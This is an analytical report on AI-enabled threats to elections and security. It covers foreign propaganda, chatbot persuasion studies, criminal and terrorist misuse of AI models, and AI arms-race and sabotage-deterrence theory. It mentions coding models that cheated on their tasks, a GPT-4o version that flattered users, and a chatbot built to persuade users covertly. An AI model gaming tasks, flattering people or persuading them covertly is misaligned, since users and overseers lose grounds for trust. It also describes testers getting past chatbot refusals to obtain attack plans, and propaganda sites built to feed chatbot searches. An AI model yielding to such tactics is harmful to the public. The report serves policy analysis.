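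Storm-1516 may not need to persuade anyone. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, argue that Russian operations now try to change what people talk about and rarely try to change what they believe. Linvill and Patrick Warren, also of Clemson, tracked Storm-1516's false stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, through social media and into Google searches. Searches are better evidence of attention than views are, because bots can inflate views and many viewers scroll past, but they don't show belief, since some people search for a story because they doubt it.

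### Iranian and Chinese operations

Anthropic also banned three accounts held by people working within or on behalf of Iranian state propaganda institutions. They used Claude mainly for administrative work, including writing operating manuals, inventing personas, compiling target lists and planning when to release messages. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, one of the operations attributed false claims to American research institutions, including Brookings and RAND. Another repackaged the Iranian security services' public reporting under personas with no visible link to the state, and promoted it through more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms.

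Those channels mostly reach Iranians, so they pose little direct threat to American elections. The plans, however, covered audiences in 20 languages. AI lets a small propaganda office plan a campaign that once needed a large staff, but does not give it a following in those languages.

The best public evidence of Chinese ambitions comes from the internal documents of GoLaxy, a company in Beijing. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University published their findings from the documents in August 2025. According to the documents, GoLaxy had built a system that collects social media data, profiles individuals, and writes tailored posts for fake accounts that can respond to real people. The company had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. The documents also describe work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan.

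GoLaxy denied running a bot network or doing election work. The profiles show an interest in American politics, but the published findings did not include an operation against American voters. A company's internal papers may exaggerate what its product can do, especially if it hopes to sell the product to the government. Profiles of politicians could be as useful for espionage or lobbying as for propaganda.

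China has tended to be more selective than Russia. US intelligence found that China tried to influence particular races in 2024. In October 2026, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes again described Chinese efforts as more targeted (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*).

### Writing propaganda for chatbots

As more people get their news from chatbots, a propagandist can try to reach them by planting material online for chatbots to pick up. A developer might collect the material as training data, or a chatbot might retrieve it in a web search while answering a question. The second way is faster and easier to arrange, because the material only has to rank well in search results when somebody asks.

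The Pravda network appears to be trying this. Its well over a hundred websites republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram posts in dozens of languages, producing millions of articles a year. The sites have few human readers and are awkward to use, so several research groups suspect they are aimed at search engines and chatbots.

Two tests of how well it works produced different results. In March 2025, the rating company NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread, and they repeated the claims 33% of the time. Some of the questions were neutral, but others assumed the claim was true or openly asked for help spreading it. Later that year, a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* examined 416 answers from four chatbots. Only 5% repeated the disinformation, and 8% cited the network, mostly on narrow subjects that reputable outlets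 had hardly covered.

The lower figures are probably closer to what an ordinary user would have seen in 2025, though the chatbots have changed since. Based on those figures, the danger also seems greatest for obscure claims. A false story about a little-known congressional candidate may be all a chatbot can find, because it doesn't compete with thousands of accurate articles, as a story about a famous politician would.

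Developers can tell chatbots to ignore known propaganda sites, but propaganda operators can hide where a story came from. The fake Malaysian news outlet republished articles from Russian and Chinese state media without attribution, and a filter that blocked only the original sites would miss the copies. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reported that US officials and researchers worried about attempts to manipulate chatbots before the midterms, but the article described no case of voters receiving planted answers.

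### How persuasive AI is in experiments

In controlled experiments, AI can change political opinions more than most campaign advertising does. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot about the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot increased support for its assigned candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Political advertising typically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. The chatbot's effect was larger for a Massachusetts ballot question about psychedelic drugs, perhaps because people had weaker views on it than on Donald Trump or Kamala Harris.

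*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Averaged across conditions, the models moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The paper estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message from the same model.

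The most effective instruction was to supply many facts and much evidence. Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, which suggests the GoLaxy profiles may be less useful for persuasion than they seem. Asking for many facts also made some models less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o concentrated on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to invent information also made it less accurate, but not significantly more persuasive.

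A propagandist would not need a frontier model. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open-weight model write at least 12 replies at each turn of a conversation. They then sent the reply that a second model, trained to predict which replies would change people's minds, rated highest. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching that of a much larger commercial model.

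*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two experiments. The first, with 12,988 participants, also compared AI with campaign advertisements. On college tuition for illegal immigrants, a conversation with AI increased support by 20.3 percentage points, and a video advertisement increased it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, AI moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement, based on an earlier study. However, the advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, so part of AI's advantage may come from the extra attention.

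AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 14,779 British adults. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI increased the share who signed a real petition, using their name and email address, by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The versions that relied on information changed opinions most but were the least effective at getting signatures. Most of the additional signatures came from people who already supported the cause.

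Lisa Kaplan, who founded Alethea, thinks that Russian posts late in a campaign aim to provoke anger or fear and so affect who turns out. If so, experiments that measure only opinions would miss much of the effect. Experiments can also measure whether people sign a petition, but signing takes almost no effort and voting takes more, so the results may not carry over to turnout.

### Why laboratory results may not carry over to elections

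Participants in these experiments were paid to talk to the AI, so the experiments did not test whether it could get voters' attention. In Lin's study, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Real voters can end the conversation, and they also hear from the other side.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much covert persuasion by a chatbot changes people's views. They built a chatbot for everyday use and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. Over the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly tried to persuade some of them about a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Some of the others had a single, openly persuasive conversation about it at the end.

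Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved opinion on a basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36. In a ballot on the question, these effects would have been worth about 1 and 21 percentage points. The chatbot found an opening to raise the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and it never mentioned a basic income to 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade, even though the researchers had chosen the subject partly because it would come up easily. Only about 0.7% of conversations on the platform were about the midterms.

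Lack of exposure only partly explains the small effect. Among people who received at least one persuasive message because of the experiment, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert messages were brief, with a median of 54 words about a basic income per conversation, compared with 212 when the persuasion was open. Users were also more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

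Velez and colleagues tested what a company could do with its own chatbot. A foreign government is in a weaker position because it does not control ChatGPT or Claude and has to get Americans to talk to its accounts or read its posts. Posts are more like static messages, which were less persuasive than conversation in the 2025 British experiments.

Even a small effect could decide a very close race. Suppose an operation gets 1% of a state's 5 million voters into a conversation and 2% of those people switch sides. Those 1,000 switched votes would move the margin by 2,000. George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes in 2000, which gave him the presidency. But few races are that close, and an operator would have to choose the right one in advance.

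### What investigators found in 2024 and 2026

US intelligence agencies found no evidence that a foreign adversary successfully interfered in the 2024 presidential election, according to *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026). Matishak cites anonymous sources familiar with a classified assessment that the agencies completed in 2025. Russia, Iran and China all ran influence campaigns. Russia's was the most significant and sought to help Trump and damage Harris.

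The agencies had reached similar conclusions after the 2020 and 2022 elections. Foreign governments had mostly avoided trying to hack election systems, which is technically difficult, because they thought influence campaigns would work better. Propaganda may still have affected voters even where no interference succeeded. Investigators can look for altered records, but they can't compare voters with a similar electorate that never saw the propaganda.

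Public evidence about the November 3, 2026 midterms is still preliminary. Two weeks before the vote, Himes said that nothing suggested any foreign country had "the capability or the intent to do interference", but he described the influence activity as robust. On Election Day, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*, reported a bomb threat that briefly moved voting outdoors at a polling place in Ohio. Equipment problems in New York and Florida led to unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering with the vote. Ordinary faults can therefore produce the kind of distrust Russia tries to create, even without a foreign operation.

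CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) concluded nine days later that neither AI-made advertisements nor foreign operations appeared to have changed the result. Experts told the broadcaster that the real harm may have been deeper division and less trust. This is plausible, but such harm is even harder to measure than an effect on votes, and Americans were divided and distrustful before generative AI existed. The intelligence agencies finished their study of the 2024 election the following year, so a comparable judgement on 2026 may be months away.

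### The dispute over US counter-influence units

The Trump administration closed or cut most of the federal units that tracked foreign influence. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department office that had replaced the Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda abroad. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced she would dismantle the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on foreign influence.

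The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also pulled back from helping states protect their elections. Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the agency ran a war room in 2024, exchanged intelligence with state and local officials, and warned the public about foreign disinformation. The newspaper expected the agency to be "largely absent" on Election Day in 2026.

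The administration mainly argues that these units threatened Americans' freedom of speech. On his first day back in office, Trump signed an order that accused the previous administration of pressing social media companies to suppress lawful speech in the name of fighting misinformation. Rubio said the State Department office had spent millions of dollars to silence Americans. Gabbard called the intelligence centre redundant and said the previous administration had used it to justify censorship. Bondi wanted to free resources for other priorities and to prevent abuses of prosecutors' powers.

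Federal officials had contacted platforms about posts by Americans. In 2024 the Supreme Court heard a challenge to these contacts but ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, so it did not decide whether the contacts had violated the First Amendment.

Critics reply that the government can expose a foreign operation without asking anyone to remove a post. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say*, reported that states and technology companies were getting less federal help even as AI made foreign operations easier. O'Neill (2026), in *Foreign Threats to U.S. Elections Are Maturing Faster Than the Defenses*, doubts that the election security system can adapt as quickly as foreign capabilities are growing. Trump himself warned in a televised address in July 2026 that election infrastructure was vulnerable to foreign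 attack, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*

Storm-1516's methods make the disagreement harder to settle. The operation posts a fake video from a fake account, then relies on Americans to repeat the story. If a foreign agent controls the account from abroad, the First Amendment does not protect its posts, but it does protect the many Americans who believe the story and repeat it. A government warning that identifies the original video as a Russian fake would not remove their posts, although it could still damage the reputation of people who shared the video in good faith.

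The agencies still study the problem, even though their public threat assessment for 2026 barely mentioned it. Warner and Himes had read a recent classified report on foreign election meddling, and they said their access to intelligence had improved under Gabbard's successor, Jay Clayton. In October 2024, US intelligence officials publicly attributed the torn-ballot video to Russia within about a day, but in October 2026, most of the public warnings about Storm-1516 came from university researchers, private companies and two Democrats, whose party was the operation's main target.

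## Sabotage and terrorism by non-state groups

Terrorists, criminals and hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause) can use the same commercial AI models as foreign governments, though they usually have less money and fewer skilled people. Of these groups, criminals who steal data and demand payment have used AI most effectively so far. The attackers in a few recent bombings and shootings consulted chatbots, but nobody has shown that any of these attacks depended on AI.

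### Who the actors are

Organised terrorist groups use violence to force political change. The U.S. Intelligence Community estimates that al-Qa'ida has 15,000 to 28,000 members worldwide and ISIS 12,000 to 18,000. A group of that size can train people, pool their skills and try again after a failed plot, but each time it fails, it may lose some operatives and expose others.

Lone attackers may share a group's ideology without meeting a member. The agencies consider lone offenders based in the United States the most likely source of a terrorist attack there. These attackers usually get only one attempt, because it ends in their death or arrest, so a chatbot's mistake can ruin the plan. By contrast, a criminal whose AI agent fails to break into one company can try another.

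| Actor | Main aim | Usual resources | Cost of failure | Where AI could help most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organised terrorists | Political change through violence | Members, money, sometimes territory | High | Recruitment, propaganda, planning |
| Lone attackers | A cause, revenge or notoriety | Little money or training | Very high | Planning, technical advice |
| Criminals | Money | Hacking tools, stolen passwords, partners | Low | Finding victims, sorting stolen data |
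| Hacktivists | Publicity, or harm to opponents | One person or a few volunteers | Low | Technical work |

AI models still make mistakes, so they are most useful to people who can tolerate failure. This may be one reason most documented cases involve hacking. Another is that AI and security companies publish reports on many of the intrusions they investigate, while police often keep the details of terrorist plots secret.

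The categories also overlap. Governments sometimes pose as hacktivists to hide their role, and a criminal who breaks into a power company's network could sell that access to someone who wants to cause a blackout.

### Recruitment and propaganda

Al-Qa'ida and ISIS now look online for attackers who already live in the United States. The U.S. Intelligence Community says that short, sensational videos draw viewers into closed online communities, and that teenagers were behind a significant share of Islamist plots in the country in 2025. Authorities stopped at least 15 US-based Islamists that year. Gabbard told senators that roughly half of the plotters had been in contact with Islamist terrorists online.

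AI can translate this material and produce more of it. A recruiter can handle only so many of the conversations that follow, and AI could take over some of them. The China-based operator who used Claude to approach possible informants in Syria has already shown that a model can do similar work in a language its user does not speak.

The experiments on political persuasion suggest that most people would ignore such an approach, but a terrorist recruiter needs very few converts. A message that persuades one person in 100,000 is useless in an election, but it would produce ten recruits if it reached a million people. The public evidence does not show that an AI has recruited anyone for an attack in the United States. Gabbard's figure covers all kinds of online contact.

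The most direct evidence of a terrorist group using AI comes from Nigeria. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that former Boko Haram members said the group began using AI years ago, for fighting and daily operations as well as propaganda. The research consisted of 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province (Ingram, *the handler was the app*).

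Former members may misremember or exaggerate, and they cannot know how well the group would have done without a chatbot. Boko Haram's fighters can also practise together and learn from a failed raid, so they have more chances than a plotter in an American city to discover that the chatbot was wrong.

### Data theft and extortion

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish stolen data unless the victims paid, and some demands exceeded $500,000. Claude helped break into the networks, chose which data to take, worked out how much to demand from the victims based on their finances, and wrote the ransom notes.

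This appears to be the extortion case Gabbard cited to the Senate. Defense One placed the case in China, but she names no country in the official transcript.

A year later, several criminals were working this way. Anthropic linked some of them to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to leak it. The suspected affiliates used their own tools and did not seem to work closely together. One ran software that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside.

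The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the company to pay. They also got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. Another affiliate broke into a single software company and obtained data belonging to about 200 of the company's customers.

Anthropic found that the operators often did not understand the networks they had entered. They gave the AI a general goal, such as finding customer data, and let it work out the details. Anthropic concluded that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers".

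That conclusion may be too broad for ShinyHunters, which was already known for large thefts. AI more clearly helped the criminals work faster and reach more victims than do things they couldn't do before. Most of the intrusions began with compromised passwords or keys, an old problem that organisations can reduce without new technology.

The affiliates also stole their victims' AI access keys, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The victim paid for the computing, and the activity appeared to come from a legitimate customer. An AI company can ban a criminal's account, but it must then notice if the same person returns under someone else's name.

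Another criminal, a Russian speaker, wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The attacker stole some keys but never reached the model. Criminals are therefore already trying to steal access to stronger models, in addition to using them for theft.

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, news organisations and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, which runs many of the world's websites, and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform. Some of the records included people's political opinions, and a search tool then made it easier to expose individuals.

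A single person doing all this is better evidence of uplift than an established gang doing it faster. But the hacktivist also built specialised software and may already have been a good programmer, so the case is weak evidence of what a beginner could achieve.

### Two bombings in 2025

On January 1, 2025, an active-duty US Army Special Forces soldier shot himself in a truck that then exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. Seven people had minor injuries. Police said the soldier had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and the local sheriff called it the first US case they knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. OpenAI said the chatbot had given publicly available information and warned against illegal activity. The FBI regarded the case mainly as a suicide.

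On May 17, 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. The FBI called it terrorism. Federal prosecutors later said the bomber had used an AI chat program to research explosives. They charged a second man with supplying materials and said the two had experimented together. The second man died in custody before trial, so no court tested these claims.

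AI probably contributed little in both cases. The Las Vegas bomber had military training, and the Palm Springs bomber allegedly had a human partner who provided materials and practical help. The chatbots may have saved them time, but no published evidence shows that either man needed one to complete any step.

The chat records also helped investigators. A person who asks a chatbot for advice may leave a written record of the plan with a company that can suspend the user's account or give the conversation to police. This protection is weaker when the attacker runs an open-weight model at home.

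Authorities say that gunmen in Florida and Canada have since also used AI to plan mass shootings, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Mass shootings were common before chatbots, so investigators would need to compare what each gunman asked with what he already knew to tell whether the AI's advice mattered.

### Testing chatbots as attack planners

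In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, posed as an attacker to see what help ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would give. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, all four produced feasible plans in less than 12 hours, two for bombings in cities and two for attacks on the electrical grid. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

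In every case, the chatbots refused, removed information or suspended the account, but investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques. GAO found that AI's contribution was to assemble existing information in hours, a job that might otherwise take weeks or months.

GAO tested each platform only once, so its results do not show how often an attacker would succeed. The investigators may have been better than a typical attacker at asking questions and recognising a bad answer. The test had no comparison group using a search engine, and the investigators did not have to buy anything, build anything or avoid arrest. The companies told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the test.

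A larger benchmark supports the same conclusion. Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models and judged about a third of the answers useful to an attacker, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026).

AI companies have concentrated their safety work on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, which could kill the most people. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that they should give conventional attacks similar importance and hire experts in terrorism. Conventional attacks are much more likely and can be very deadly. The New Orleans attacker killed 15 people on the same day as the Las Vegas explosion, using tactics that ISIS had promoted. But these tactics are simple, so a chatbot is less useful for them, which is a reason for companies to put more effort into safeguards against weapons that are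 hard to make.

### Why infrastructure is exposed but hard to destroy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says AI could make terrorism worse by making it easier to develop biological weapons and to carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power, water, fuel and hospitals. Private companies and local authorities run most American infrastructure, and they keep pumps, valves and control computers for decades. Engineers designed many of these before anyone expected to connect them to the internet, and operators later connected them so that staff could monitor them remotely.

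After breaking into a plant's computer system, a saboteur still has to learn that plant's equipment and layout, usually without a copy to practise on. Data theft requires less of this work because copying files is much the same at every company, and the thief can see immediately whether it worked.

Plants' protections against accidents also help protect them from sabotage. Circuit breakers cut off dangerous currents, relief valves release pressure, and staff can often take over by hand. In 2017, intruders reached the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant, but they triggered a shutdown that led to their discovery. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and staff restored it within hours by operating the equipment manually. Both groups probably had government backing.

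Malware can cause lasting physical damage. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. But its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, had resources that few terrorist groups have: years to prepare, detailed intelligence about the plant, and centrifuges to test the malware on.

An attacker can cause serious disruption without breaking machinery. In 2021, criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to much of the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution, and drivers in several states ran short of gasoline. Erasing data can be equally disruptive. The U.S. Intelligence Community reports that a hacking group linked to Iran claimed on March 11, 2026, to have wiped 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company.

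AI could make it easier for data thieves to commit sabotage by explaining unfamiliar control systems to them. Claude Mythos Preview has completed an attack on a simulated industrial system, though a simulation cannot show how long real damage would last. In the ShinyHunters cases, operators who broke into an energy company claimed that they could control the current of electric vehicle chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic does not report that they used this access, but criminals looking for data may have gained control of physical equipment they had not planned to attack.

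### A first major attack, or gradual change

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, an October 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a large attack. It describes two hypothetical scenarios and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack might occur. Nobody can fully test these predictions until such an attack happens.

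Pazzanese (2026) interviewed the computer scientist Stephen Casper in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* Casper counts an attack as major if it passes the casualty or damage thresholds in California's SB 53. The Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombings fall far below those thresholds. Casper expects the first major attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

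That expectation would be hard to prove wrong, because it excludes only closed models with good safeguards. If a closed model helped a terrorist, people might decide afterward that its safeguards had been poor. A fair test would need a standard for good safeguards that everyone agreed on beforehand. The nine predictions also leave out conventional attacks, although ISIS killed 130 people in and around Paris in 2015 without chemical, biological or cyber weapons.

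Subrahmanian (2026) takes a calmer view in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in July 2026. Subrahmanian expects AI to make propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning easier, but not to transform terrorism suddenly. Subrahmanian also expects AI to improve counterterrorism, though at some risk of excessive surveillance.

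Broekaert and Clarke take a similarly measured view, based on how the Islamic State adopted earlier technologies. They still warn governments not to overlook open-source models or "black swans", rare events with large effects that few people foresee. Open models deserve attention because they are effective, free and less scrutinized than the leading companies' products, as War on the Rocks points out.

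The two views are compatible, since gradual improvements can add up to a large increase in danger. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers three things that determine the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

If AI raised each of these three factors by 20%, expected harm would rise by about 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.73). The paper rates help with planning as a more likely cause of such increases than AI-enabled coordination, about which it expresses the least certainty.

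A few years without a major attack would not show how fast the danger is growing. Suppose major attacks happen at random, once every 20 years on average, and AI doubles that rate. The chance of a decade without one would fall from about 61% to 37%, so that outcome would still be fairly likely. Smaller attacks and failed plots would provide evidence sooner, if police published what the plotters asked AI to do and whether the answers helped.

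## Arms racing between states

Two governments can endanger each other even if neither wants a war. Each may build stronger AI mainly because it fears what the other would do with it. This competition can lead one side to release a system it has not tested properly, or to attack the other's laboratories before they succeed. China is the main rival of the United States. The two countries' leaders discussed AI at three meetings in 2026 while their governments kept competing over chips and models.

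### How rivalry becomes a threat

The political scientist Robert Jervis attributed the security dilemma to uncertainty. A government that cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is for defence or attack tends to assume the worst and arm itself, which gives the rival the same reason to arm. Between 1945 and 1962, such uncertainty led the United States and the Soviet Union into repeated crises, including over Berlin and Cuba.

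*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers that considers whether AI will do the same. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the papers. Sarah Kreps points out that analysts can count missiles, but progress in AI happens in code, datasets and private computing centres that outsiders rarely see. Companies also do much of the work, so a rival may mistake a company's decision for government policy.

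Fear of a rival's lead is greatest if that lead could be decisive. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes two kinds of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue others without affecting their nuclear deterrent, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also escape nuclear retaliation, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down every missile.

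James Fearon, writing in the RAND collection, doubts that AI could enable a state to disarm a nuclear rival in a first strike. The attacker would have to find and destroy nearly every weapon on the first try, without having rehearsed against the real enemy. The defender could use decoys, move its launchers at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Fearon therefore expects nuclear powers to remain vulnerable to one another even if AI strengthens their economies and conventional forces.

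Even if Fearon is right, a government may still act on its fears. Karl Mueller, also writing in the collection, warns that leaders who believe a rival is about to gain the ability to launch a disarming first strike might launch a preventive attack to stop it from becoming stronger later. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. RAND's list of AGI problems calls this danger instability, and command software that leaves less time to catch mistakes would make it worse.

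Competition can also cause accidents. Miles Brundage, who led the 2018 report on malicious use, argues in the same collection that AI companies already cut corners. By 2025 they typically gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did so. Better methods may partly explain the shorter testing, but Brundage replies that they should also have caught more faults before release. Yet OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and several coding models cheated on their tasks.

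### A model of the race

How much safety would competitors give up in order to win? Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, answered this with a simple mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and three quantities describe them:

- **Capability (c)** is a team's skill at building AI. It can be anything from 0 to a maximum, µ, and every value is equally likely.
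- **Safety (s)** is how careful the team chooses to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **Enmity (e)** is how much a team minds another team's success. At 0, it does not care who succeeds. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team has a skill level c and chooses a level of precaution s. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster at 0. The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If µ is large, one team is often so far ahead that the others could not catch up by being careless.

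Suppose state A has a capability of 0.8 and state B has 0.5, and both know this. If A were completely safe, its score would be 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and B could beat it by lowering its own safety to just under 0.7. A would then lower its safety to get back in front, and B might respond again. To overtake, B always has to be less careful than A by more than the gap in capability, Δ, which is 0.3 here. B's chance of success if it overtakes is therefore about s − Δ, where s is A's safety. If B lets A win, the outcome is worth (1 − e)s to B. Overtaking is worthwhile for B only if

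s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ / e

A can therefore set its safety as high as Δ / e without losing the race. With full enmity (e = 1), its safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, A can raise its safety to 0.6, and the chance of disaster drops to 40%. A close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one in this model. With full enmity and a gap of only 0.05 between the two states, the chance of disaster rises to 95%.

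Armstrong and colleagues also averaged over all possible capabilities, under different assumptions about what the teams know. If no team knows even its own capability, for example, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ / (en), where n is the number of teams, or zero if µ is at least en. Their formulas give these results:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
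|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and extra teams usually increase it. Extra teams do not increase the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks in such a race, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

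Surprisingly, the modeled race is safest when no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and so does a leader who knows that a rival is close behind. Real laboratories know more than this, because they run the same tests on one another's public models within days of release.

The percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model assumes that each bit of caution slows a team by the same amount, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that coming second has no value of its own. If safety work also made a system more reliable and useful, a team might lose little by doing it. The model also leaves out warnings from small accidents, agreements between the teams, and attacks by one team on another. Its most useful result is probably the formula Δ / e, because it shows how a lead could let a team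 take precautions without losing its place, though a real government might use the lead for something else.

### Whether the danger peaks before or after human-level AI

Kreps argues that the most dangerous period comes before AGI, when governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge each other. A faster race that others could observe might therefore be safer than a slow, secret one.

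Kreps also thinks that AGI could calm crises. A government could use it to simulate how a rival would see a blockade or sanctions, and what might happen next. If rivals ran similar simulations, they might at least agree on the likely consequences of a move. But two governments might get different answers, or trust the same wrong one. Kreps also accepts that AI errors could build up through a chain of decisions.

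Brundage considers speed the problem. The faster AI improves, the less time there is to test it and write rules, and the more damage a careless release can do. Better information about rivals would not solve this, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues it often increases the risk of an accident. Kreps, however, is concerned with wars that start from misjudgement. Publishing a laboratory's progress could make such a war less likely but an accident more likely.

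Their timetables also differ. In September 2025, Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. AI progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's timetable. Faster progress shortens the period Kreps fears, but Kreps's argument also requires that governments and competing firms can see test results and the scale of training, which faster progress does not ensure. Kreps concedes that a state which reveals this information while its rival does not may put itself at a disadvantage.

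### Deterrence by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that fear of attack could hold the race back. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who headed Scale AI at the time. It calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, its rivals would fear both that it would succeed and that it would lose control of the result. They would sabotage the project before it was finished, and the expectation of sabotage would deter all states from trying.

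The methods form a ladder of increasing severity:

1. **Espionage.** Spies read the developers' messages and find out what they are building.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers tamper with the training data or the model, so that it turns out worse than expected.
3. **Open cyberattacks.** Hackers disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. **Physical attacks.** Missiles or saboteurs destroy the data centre or its power plant.
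5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The three authors believe this situation already exists, because sabotage is much easier than protection. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, could cost several hundred billion dollars, and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

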